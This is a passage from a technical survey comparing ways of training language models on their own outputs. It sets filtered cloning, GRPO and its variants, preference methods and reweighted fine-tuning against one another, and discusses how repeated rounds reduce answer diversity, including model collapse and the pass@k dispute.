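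Some projects run many more rounds. *MPS-Prover* (2025) used 26 to collect proofs of more than 30,000 theorems, with about 6 million proof steps. A filter becomes less useful when a round yields few new proofs. *BFS-Prover* (2025) therefore uses fine-tuning only after rounds that produce plenty of new data, and otherwise uses preference training, which also learns from failed steps.

### Software agents

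Agents that repair software can be scored with the tests that come with a program, but each attempt may take dozens of actions. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first fine-tuned an agent on successful attempts, then trained it with online reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning gave an initial boost by teaching the agent to interact correctly with its environment. After both stages, the agent solved 39.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

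*SWE-Dev* (2025) explored both filtered fine-tuning and offline reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 23.4 per cent of problems, and its 32-billion-parameter model solved 36.6 per cent. Raising the larger model's limit from 30 to 75 interactions per problem increased its score from 34.0 to 36.6 per cent without further training.

Many software agents train on filtered attempts that they did not generate themselves. *SWE-Next* (2026) selected 3,700 attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini for fine-tuning other models. The training step is the same filtered cloning as in ReST-EM, but the fine-tuned model never generates data for another round, so its progress depends on what the stronger models can already do.

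## Comparisons with policy-gradient and preference methods

Filtered cloning discards failed answers, so when a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, nine of every ten answers go unused. It also keeps training on answers an earlier version of the model wrote. Policy-gradient methods penalise failures and usually sample new answers every few updates, but their training is more complicated and can become unstable. Preference methods learn from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Since 2025, several groups have compared these approaches using the same models and problems, mostly in mathematics.

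### How GRPO uses failed answers

The usual rival is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, call it a de facto standard. PPO needs a critic about as large as the language model itself. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

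advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Every token in an answer is weighted by that answer's advantage. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scores are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is correct, the weight is √((1 − p)/p) for each correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each wrong one. The table applies these formulas to a group of eight answers.

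| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer | Total positive weight, GRPO | Total positive weight, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 8 |

A plain filter gives the most influence to problems the model already solves, whereas GRPO gives the most to problems the model solves half the time and none to those it always or never solves.

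GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which allows several updates on the same batch. The algorithm computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a wrong answer stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Penalising wrong answers seems to use information that a filter discards. On average, however, it gives the same update. Let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the model's correct answers and g₋ the average over its wrong ones. The average over all answers is zero, so

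p · g₊ + (1 − p) · g₋ = 0, and therefore −(1 − p) · g₋ = p · g₊

The left side of the second equation is the expected update from only penalising wrong answers. The right side is the policy gradient derived earlier, which only rewards correct answers.

This equality holds only on average over many fresh samples, and a real batch contains only a few answers per prompt. Suppose that the next token can be W, which is wrong, or A or B, which are both correct, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Each has a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Rewarding a sampled A raises A's logit by 0.7 units and lowers W's by 0.6 and B's by 0.1. Penalising a sampled W lowers W's logit by 0.4 and raises A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. Averaged over many samples, rewarding and penalising have identical effects. But rewarding a batch that contains A but not B lowers B's logit, although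 B is correct. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use gradients of this kind to explain why training on correct answers alone narrows the range of answers a model gives, while penalties spread probability over alternatives that the model already treats as plausible.

To isolate the effect of the baseline, Carrino and colleagues trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems with eight answers to each, giving 1 point for a correct result and 0.1 for the right format. They ran REINFORCE with these raw scores and again with GRPO's group-relative advantages. Since the raw scores are never negative, the raw-score version is reward-weighted cloning on fresh samples. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 53.1 per cent with group-relative advantages and 44.7 with raw scores. For one with 1.5 billion, the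 scores were 72.7 and 63.6. For a Llama model with 1 billion, the difference was only 2.2 points.

### Filtered cloning and GRPO on the same problems

Four groups have compared filtered cloning directly with GRPO or a close variant. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems at a time. Zhu and colleagues used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight answers to each. Chen and colleagues trained for about 5,000 updates on 17,000 problems. For their largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, they used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, instead of GRPO.

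In each experiment, filtered cloning, which learns only from successes, also sampled new answers during training, so the table mainly shows how much of the gain is lost by discarding failures. The last column is the gain from filtered cloning divided by the gain from GRPO or DAPO.

| Experiment | Untrained | Filtered cloning | GRPO or DAPO | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrino, Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 41.5 | 14.1 | 50.9 | none |
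| Carrino, Llama 1B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 76% |
| Carrino, Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.1 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 60% |
| Xiong, Llama 3B, three benchmarks | 13.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 84% |
| Xiong, Qwen 7B, three benchmarks | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 88% |
| Zhu, Qwen 7B, MATH | 63.2 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 83% |
| Chen, Qwen 7B, six benchmarks | 31.6 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 93% |
| Chen, Qwen 32B, six benchmarks | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 77% |

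Filtered cloning achieves most of the gain in every case except that of the smallest model, which ended far below its starting point. Carrino and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of eight answers to each prompt, apparently even when all were wrong, and this may have hurt the weakest model most.

These shares probably overstate how well the simple method does, because part of the gain comes from learning to give a well-formed answer reliably. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 500-problem subset of MATH depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and sample from it. Chen and colleagues report 69.0 per cent, while Xiong and colleagues report 41.3. Filtered cloning falls further behind on harder problems. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition for school students, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 and 19.1 per cent after filtered cloning,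 compared with 44.1 and 33.4 after DAPO. On AMC, an easier competition, filtered cloning was slightly ahead, at 92.4 against 90.9.

Xiong and colleagues also found that some of the apparent disadvantage of discarding failures came from training on old samples. They used each batch for several updates, and plain cloning did not correct for changes in the model between updates. To correct for this, they multiplied each token's gradient by the ratio of its current to its old probability, with GRPO's clipping, and still used only correct answers. This version, RAFT++, scored 56.1 with the Qwen model, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3. With the Llama model it scored 27.6, closing about two thirds of the gap to GRPO. Using the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain cloning.

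RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its progress then slowed as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept RAFT++'s answers more varied and improved its later results.

Training on incorrect answers can also do harm. With the Llama model, REINFORCE with scores of 1 and −1 and no baseline reached only 24.2, less than plain filtered cloning. Removing the prompts for which no sampled answer was correct improved it considerably. On such a prompt, every update makes the sampled answers less likely without identifying a better one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores these prompts. This can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting each prompt's average score also gives these prompts zero weight, but that change alone did not improve the training reward in the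 same experiments.

### Training on failures alone

The algebra above implies that a model should be able to learn from its mistakes alone, and Zhu and colleagues tested this by training on only the wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent, slightly more than the 74.1 per cent it reached by training on only the correct answers. Training on wrong answers also kept the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts at 96.9 per cent, while training on correct answers cut it to 91.2 per cent.

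The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the long reasoning switched off. Training on failures raised its score on MATH to 94.0 per cent, almost the 94.5 per cent it achieves with the reasoning switched on. Training on successes did not improve its score. Zhu and colleagues infer that rewarding successes strengthens whatever the model already does most often, even if it has a better method available.

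Penalties redistribute probability among answers that were already likely under the model, so they help only if some of those answers are good. All the models in this study were from the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics. Training on failures alone became harmful after hundreds of updates. Adding back the correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this decline and gave a score of 76.6 per cent on MATH.

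Chen and colleagues bring failures into a supervised loss. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its correct and its wrong answers:

π_old = p · π₊ + (1 − p) · π₋

The network represents π₊, the policy that developers want. Rearranging the formula gives an implied π₋, and training raises the likelihood of wrong answers under π₋, which lowers their probability under π₊. If u is the ratio of the current probability to the old one, the loss is −log u for a correct answer and −log[(1 − p·u)/(1 − p)] for a wrong one. When u = 1 and hard prompts get a suitable extra weight, the gradient of this loss is identical to GRPO's.

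With the 7-billion-parameter model, NFT scored 51.7 on average, compared with 48.3 for filtered cloning and 51.2 for DAPO. With the larger model, NFT scored 59.2, filtered cloning 52.8 and DAPO 59.9. This is good evidence that filtered cloning trails DAPO because it ignores failures, not because it uses supervised training, since NFT closes the gap with a likelihood loss. Very heavy penalties on wrong answers whose probability was rising made NFT worse.

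### Negative weights on old samples

With fresh samples, penalties limit themselves, because a model seldom samples an answer that has become unlikely. A stored dataset still contains that answer, and each pass penalises it again. Without a correction, the objective for stored answers is

average of log π over correct answers − average of log π over wrong answers

with each average counting its share of the data. Halving a wrong answer's probability always adds the same amount to this objective, whether the probability falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 0.002 to 0.001. The real benefit shrinks to nothing, but training can keep raising the objective by pushing a few stored answers towards zero, which eventually damages the rest of the model.

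*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* presents TOPR, an algorithm that limits this. Correct answers keep their full weight, as in cloning. TOPR multiplies each wrong answer's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, capped at 1, so the penalty fades as the answer becomes less likely. The table gives the weight of ∇ log π for a wrong answer.

| Current probability relative to the old one | No correction | PPO-style clipping | TOPR |
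|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine tenths | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

TOPR applies the ratio to the whole answer, while PPO and GRPO usually apply it to each token. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2 per cent less likely, token-level clipping has no effect, but the whole answer's probability and its weight in TOPR both fall to less than 2 per cent of their old values.

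In the experiments, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained on this fixed set for one pass. REINFORCE without correction improved at first, then collapsed until most of the model's output was unusable. PPO stopped improving early because most samples soon passed its clipping limits. Training on only the correct answers was stable but ended substantially below TOPR. The test put PPO at a disadvantage, since PPO is designed for frequent new samples, but it matches the situation of a developer who has one large batch and wants to get as much from it as possible.

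Capping the ratios mattered less than expected from the theory. Uncapped ratios did as well as TOPR under default settings, which also limit the size of each update. The experimenters then loosened that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60 per cent. TOPR still improved, but with the uncapped version 31 per cent of answers were unusable, compared with 12 per cent for the untrained model.

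### How much weight failures should get

If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, subtracting a baseline c gives them weights of 1 − c and −(1 + c) respectively. Subtracting the baseline changes the expected update when the samples are stored, but not when they are fresh. If half the answers are correct, c = 0.7 gives the correct ones only 15 per cent of the total absolute weight. A baseline of −1 gives wrong answers zero weight, which is filtered cloning. GRPO uses the average score as its baseline, so correct and wrong answers always have equal total absolute weight.

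*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports the best accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH when correct answers have between 10 and 20 per cent of the weight. On GSM8K, this held whether a tenth or half of the stored answers were correct. Zhu and colleagues arrived at a similar balance with fresh samples. About 63 per cent of their model's answers are correct at the start, and giving these a tenth of their usual weight leaves them with roughly 15 per cent of the total weight.

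TOPR did even better when the data themselves had this balance. Over several rounds on GSM8K, researchers drew 64 solutions per problem, kept one correct solution and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 for a random selection. On MATH, this selection helped less in early rounds, when correct answers were scarce.

### Preference methods

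Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Its objective rises with the difference

log(π/π_ref) for the better answer − log(π/π_ref) for the worse answer

where π_ref is usually the model before training. The objective levels off as the difference grows, which makes DPO more stable on old data than penalties without correction. But only the difference counts. If the better answer's probability halves while the worse one's falls to a tenth, the objective improves although the correct answer has become less likely.

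DPO performs similarly to filtered cloning. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen model, DPO with regular new samples averaged 48.8 and filtered cloning averaged 52.3. Chen and colleagues found the two methods about level, at 48.9 and 48.3. On TOPR's fixed GSM8K data, DPO did better than PPO and much better than uncorrected REINFORCE, but much worse than TOPR. Preference pairs are still useful when people can say which of two answers is better but cannot reliably score either, a case none of these tests covers.

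### Changing the weights in supervised fine-tuning

Other researchers keep only positive examples and change their weights in the loss. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT) uses the ratio q/π_old described earlier as the extra weight. If q is the current policy, iw-SFT is nearly the same as RAFT++, so RAFT++'s gain over plain filtered cloning supports this weighting, provided the ratios are clipped.

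Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token, so it needs no record of old probabilities. Ordinary cloning raises the logit of a token with a probability of 1 per cent by 0.99 units, while DFT raises it by 0.0099. For a token at 50 per cent, the figures are 0.5 and 0.25. DFT therefore learns very little from tokens that the model considers unlikely, and its updates are largest for tokens with a probability near 50 per cent.

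On 100,000 existing solutions to mathematics problems, DFT raised a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 15.9 to 31.6 per cent across five benchmarks, while plain cloning reached 18.0. Wu and colleagues then had the same model write its own answers and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Plain cloning on these answers reached 24.0 per cent, GRPO with fresh samples 32.0 and DFT 35.4. In this test, reweighting made up for both the lack of incorrect answers and the age of the samples. However, the test covers only one small model, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which favours methods that make a model more confident.

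The theory does not fully explain this success. The proof that DFT tightens the lower bound on expected reward applies to weighting by the probability of the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues used this weighting, the model scored 15.8 per cent, no better than before training. The method worked well only when they weighted each token by its own probability.

DFT also failed on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, lowering accuracy from 31.2 to 30.1 per cent, while ordinary cloning raised it to 36.6. A new fact consists of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and DFT gives such tokens almost no weight.

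Zhu and colleagues, a separate team, later confirmed both results in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared DFT with ASFT, their version with a KL penalty, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and an older Llama model of the same size on medical questions.

| Training | Maths, 10,000 examples | Maths, 100,000 | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
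| None | 12.6 | 12.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary cloning | 16.7 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary cloning with KL penalty | 16.8 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| DFT | 27.8 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| ASFT | 28.8 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 |

DFT's advantage in mathematics held at both sizes. In medicine, it made the model worse with 10,000 examples but outperformed ordinary cloning with 100,000, so its weakness on facts may depend on the amount of data. The KL penalty did not help ordinary cloning, which suggests that the penalty corrects a problem specific to DFT's weights. With 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT (27.7 against 27.2).

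### What training makes a model forget

Fine-tuning on one task can damage performance on others. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured this after training on long worked solutions from an existing mathematics dataset. Its method, PSFT, replaces the log-likelihood with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once that ratio exceeds 1.28, the token no longer contributes to the gradient, so no single step can change its probability much. The copy is updated during training, so the model can still move far from its starting point over many steps. The table also shows the effect of adding a stage of online reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO.

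| Training | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 7B, following instructions | Llama 8B, maths | Llama 8B, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary cloning | 48.0 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| PSFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary cloning, then online training | 52.4 | 53.9 | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| PSFT, then online training | 53.3 | 73.7 | 41.8 | 71.0 |

Ordinary cloning more than halved the Llama model's ability to follow instructions, while PSFT preserved most of it but lost about one point in mathematics. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary cloning hardly helped. A short period of ordinary cloning before PSFT still caused the full drop in instruction following, so most of the damage appears to happen early, when the data differ most from what the model would write.

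The online stage raised mathematics scores by four to six points but changed instruction-following by less than two in every case. Training on a model's own answers therefore seems to disturb other skills much less than cloning another source's answers, but it does not repair skills already lost. This stage also penalised failures, so its results do not show the effect of filtered cloning alone.

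Two other experiments are relevant to that case, though only within mathematics. Fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered the score of Carrino and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder MATH problems from 38.9 to 33.2 per cent, while cloning its own correct answers to GSM8K problems raised it to 40.0. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, cloning existing solutions reduced the model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 15.9 to 12.6 per cent, while cloning its own correct answers raised it to 22.3. The smallest model in Carrino and colleagues' study is again an exception, since cloning its own answers nearly halved its MATH score.

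Training a model on its own outputs does not guarantee that it stays close to the starting model. Xiong and colleagues found that, early in training, KL divergence from the starting model grew faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. Restarting training from the original model in each round limits this drift.

### Where each method has the advantage

Filtered cloning needs neither a critic nor a second copy of the model, and it stays stable on old samples. It saves the most computing time when developers reuse a large batch of samples. Zhu and colleagues put the computing needed to train with ASFT, which reuses samples in this way, at 3 per cent of that for full reinforcement learning. If developers sample new answers every few updates, as in the direct comparisons with GRPO, generation takes the same computing time for both methods and GRPO improves the model more per sample.

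Developers can also read a filtered dataset before training. It contains the texts the model will learn to imitate, so developers can remove examples with faulty reasoning or an unwanted style. A list of failures is less informative, because it shows what the model will avoid but not what it will write instead.

These advantages matter most early in training, on problems that the model solves fairly often, and when the aim is to teach facts or formats that it rarely produces unaided. Negative examples matter more in long training runs and on hard problems, where correct answers are too few to learn from. They also help strong models that can use better methods than their default ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics problems whose final answers can be checked reliably. When an agent takes dozens of actions and fails because of one, penalising every action equally also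 punishes the good ones.

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) combines filtering with GRPO for programming problems. The method samples solutions and drops prompts whose solutions all score about the same. For prompts with at least one good solution, it takes the best one, cuts it off after a few lines and adds this opening to the prompt. The model then writes several new endings, and GRPO trains it on those. The model does not learn to copy the filtered text, which only provides a starting point.

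This makes better use of rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8 per cent chance of containing a correct answer, so GRPO usually learns nothing from the problem. If a good opening raises the success rate to 30 per cent, about 94 per cent of groups contain both correct and wrong answers. Zhoubian and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary GRPO, DAPO and a combination of ReST with DPO on several programming benchmarks.

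## What repeated rounds do to the variety of a model's answers

Training can make a model more accurate on average while narrowing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30 per cent of its attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent and B on 0.1 per cent, so its average success rate has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model was almost certain to solve both before training, but now has only a 23 per cent chance of solving B. Its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, has fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 61.

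This loss of variety matters most when a verifier can pick out one correct answer among many, as a proof checker does. It also affects later rounds, because each round trains on answers that the current model wrote, and a filter can't select a solution that the model no longer produces.

### Selection, drift and saturation

Selection reduces variety when higher-scored answers take probability from the rest. Variety can be measured as the chance that two sampled answers differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, this chance starts at 0.62. It rises slightly in the first exact round, because the best answer was the rarest, and falls to 0.09 by the fifth. If the scores are right, this concentration on the best answer is the purpose of training. When answers are scored only as right or wrong,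 selection alone does not make the correct answers less varied.

In practice, each round uses a limited number of samples, which causes sampling drift. Chance distorts the proportions of equally good answers in the sample, the next model learns those proportions, and eventually some answers vanish.

Training saturates when the model already solves most of its training problems. The verifier then gives nearly every answer the same score, so further rounds bring little improvement, though the model continues to drift.

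### How fast drift removes good answers

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a simple formula for drift in self-training. If each round keeps N equally good answers to a problem, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, on average.

The reason is that two answers drawn from the new model have a 1/N chance of being copies of the same kept answer, and therefore identical. Otherwise they are copies of two different kept answers. The old model generated those independently, so they differ as often as any two of its answers did.

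If a model uses two methods equally often and N is 10, expected diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after one round and to about 0.30 after five, which is roughly the diversity of a model that uses one method 82 per cent of the time. Drift does not change a method's expected share, so the chance that a method is eventually the only one left equals its starting share. Rare methods can disappear quickly. One that accounts for 5 per cent of correct answers has a 60 per cent chance of being absent from the ten kept in the first round.

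The formula describes pure resampling, and Zenil and colleagues do not offer it as a model of neural networks in general. A network learns methods across many problems, so a method that disappears from one problem's data may remain in another's. Lin and colleagues, for example, kept only one proof per statement when training Goedel-Prover. The formula predicts no variety after one round when N = 1, but the prover presumably learned different methods from different statements.

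The formula also omits some factors that make variety fall faster. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If a single token decides between two methods, sampling at 0.7 turns a 60:40 split into 64:36. Five such rounds turn the original split into 92:8, even with unlimited samples.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that drift can also favour common answers. In their model, training gives every correct answer it finds the same boost, however often that answer appeared. Common answers are more likely to get the boost because they are more likely to be sampled. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 20 per cent has an 83 per cent chance of appearing at least once, compared with 15 per cent for an answer with a probability of 2 per cent.

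Gai and colleagues' second cause is that common correct answers gain more probability in absolute terms than rare ones. This alone cannot reduce the variety of correct answers, because their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

### Training on unfiltered output

A model trained on unlimited, unfiltered samples of its own answers can at best copy itself exactly. Zenil and colleagues point out that self-imitation therefore does not inherently lead to improvement. When the samples are finite, the model also drifts, which can cause model collapse, the progressive loss of variety and sometimes of quality.

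In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on model-generated data progressively removes rare events and shrinks the variance of the output, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *No Model Required*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that this depends on discarding the earlier data. They proved that the error stays bounded if every generation trains on all the real and synthetic data so far, and confirmed this in experiments.

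The drift model shows why accumulation helps. The table gives the expected diversity for two equally good methods. In the third row, each example has a one-in-ten chance of coming from an outside source that uses both methods equally often. The last row starts with ten original examples, five using each method.

| Training data in each round | Start | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
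|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 new samples replace the old ones | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 100 new samples replace the old ones | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 10 new examples, on average 1 from outside | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 new samples join all the earlier data | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Larger batches only delay the loss of variety, while a steady supply of outside data stops it. Accumulating data across rounds also works, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and its chance variations have less and less effect.

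The share of training data that comes from an outside source can even shrink towards zero and the model will still come to match the source, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that initially differs from the source and trains on a mixture of its own output and the source's. If the source supplies a half of the data in the first round, then a third, a quarter and so on, the difference eventually disappears. If it supplies a quarter, then a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original difference remains. The number of samples must also grow fast enough to keep the noise small compared with the source's correction.

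Mitchell tested whether choosing more varied texts can slow collapse without outside data. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 80 long documents on 40 topics, trained on 40 of them and repeated this for six generations. Mitchell chose the 40 documents at random in one version of the experiment and took those with the highest entropy rate in another. A program estimates this rate from the text alone by finding, at each position, the shortest upcoming string of words that has not appeared earlier in the document. Long strings indicate repetition and lower the estimate.

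By the sixth generation, the entropy-rate filter had produced 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences than random selection, a 30 per cent larger vocabulary and 19 per cent less repetition. A filter based on the model's own uncertainty did not significantly improve these measures, because after one generation it gave nearly every document the same score. Filtering directly for less repetition of four-word sequences did not help either.

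The entropy-rate filter slowed collapse but did not stop it. The documents it chose at the start averaged 3.98 bits per word. After six generations, the documents the model wrote averaged 1.43 with the filter and 0.79 with random selection. Each version ran only once with this model, so the significance tests reflect differences between documents, not between training runs. The filter showed the same advantage with a smaller model.

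Accuracy on school mathematics and a broad knowledge test did not fall significantly with any filter, but on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it fell from 73 to about 65 per cent with every filter. The entropy-rate filter therefore reduces repetitive writing but does not prevent this loss of accuracy.

### When a score chooses the data

A verifier steers self-training towards particular answers, which imitation alone does not do. Mitchell cites Feng and colleagues, who argue that training on ever more synthetic data requires an external verifier, such as a stronger model or human annotators. Yi and colleagues (2025) later proved that filtering with a verifier can improve a model at first, but that the model eventually converges to whatever the verifier favours, which differs from the truth unless the verifier is perfect.

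Even a perfect score removes variety if it is graded. In the three-answer example, repeated exact rounds raise the average reward to 1.0 and reduce diversity to zero. Mixing in unfiltered data preserves alternatives but keeps the average reward permanently below 1.0. If a tenth of each round's data comes from the original model without filtering, the probability of the best answer levels off at 88 per cent, and the other two keep about 6 per cent each. Diversity settles at 0.22 and the average reward at 0.92.

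A right-or-wrong verifier creates no such trade-off in principle, because a model can answer correctly every time and still use many methods. Experiments on reasoning therefore test whether training preserves those methods in practice, usually by measuring pass@k.

### Conflicting results on pass@k

Singh and colleagues compared their larger PaLM 2 model before and after ReST-EM. After training, pass@k was higher at every k they tested, typically with the largest gap at k = 1. When the most common of 64 answers counted as the final answer, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.0 to 48.8 per cent. The model improved most on problems that it had solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time before training.

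Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite at large k. They compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 per cent at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

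When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while its pass@256 steadily fell. Training increased the number of problems that the model never solved. Six policy-gradient algorithms gave similar results. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to sample but does not teach fundamentally new reasoning.

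Guessing could explain part of the base models' advantage. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. A base model whose answers vary widely is more likely to hit the right one by luck than a trained model that repeats its answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. A program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck, so the programming results also suggest that guessing is not the main cause.

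Several differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Singh and colleagues ran at most three rounds and restarted from the original model each time, whereas policy-gradient training makes hundreds of updates to one model. Singh and colleagues also measured pass@k at a sampling temperature of 1.0, while Yue and colleagues used 0.6. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, the gap remained.

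Singh and colleagues may also have tested too few attempts to see the base model overtake the trained one. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO led its base model by 9.5 points at one attempt and by 0.7 at 2,048, but was 3.8 points behind at 8,192. The gap in the ReST-EM results also tended to be largest at one attempt.

Filtered cloning does not by itself preserve the variety of a model's answers. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, training on only correct answers lowered pass@256 on MATH. But a single round of cloning raised one theorem prover's success rate even when it had thousands of attempts. The number of updates and the restarts therefore look like better explanations for the ReST-EM result than the choice between cloning and policy gradients, though these experiments did not isolate their effects.

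Drift is probably not the whole cause of the losses that Yue and colleagues found. They raised the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, which in the simple model would cut drift to about a quarter, but pass@k improved only slightly.

### The dispute in 2026

The most detailed reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attributes the fall in pass@k to training for too long. The team, which is not the one that developed NFT, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the MATH training problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent of the training weight. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on test problems stayed near 72 per cent.

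The later passes made repeated sampling less effective. On two harder benchmarks, the last fifteen passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues argue that most updates cannot raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost always include a correct one. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can also concentrate probability on fewer solutions. They therefore trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

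Those updates can only make wrong answers less likely, since the batch contains no correct ones. Neither filtered cloning nor standard GRPO can use this remedy, because both get no training signal from problems on which every attempt fails.

Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the total fell. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

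*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends counting the problems a model can no longer solve after training, as well as reporting its final score. It tests a method meant to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that the base model rarely solves. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving this ability, though the experiments cover only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

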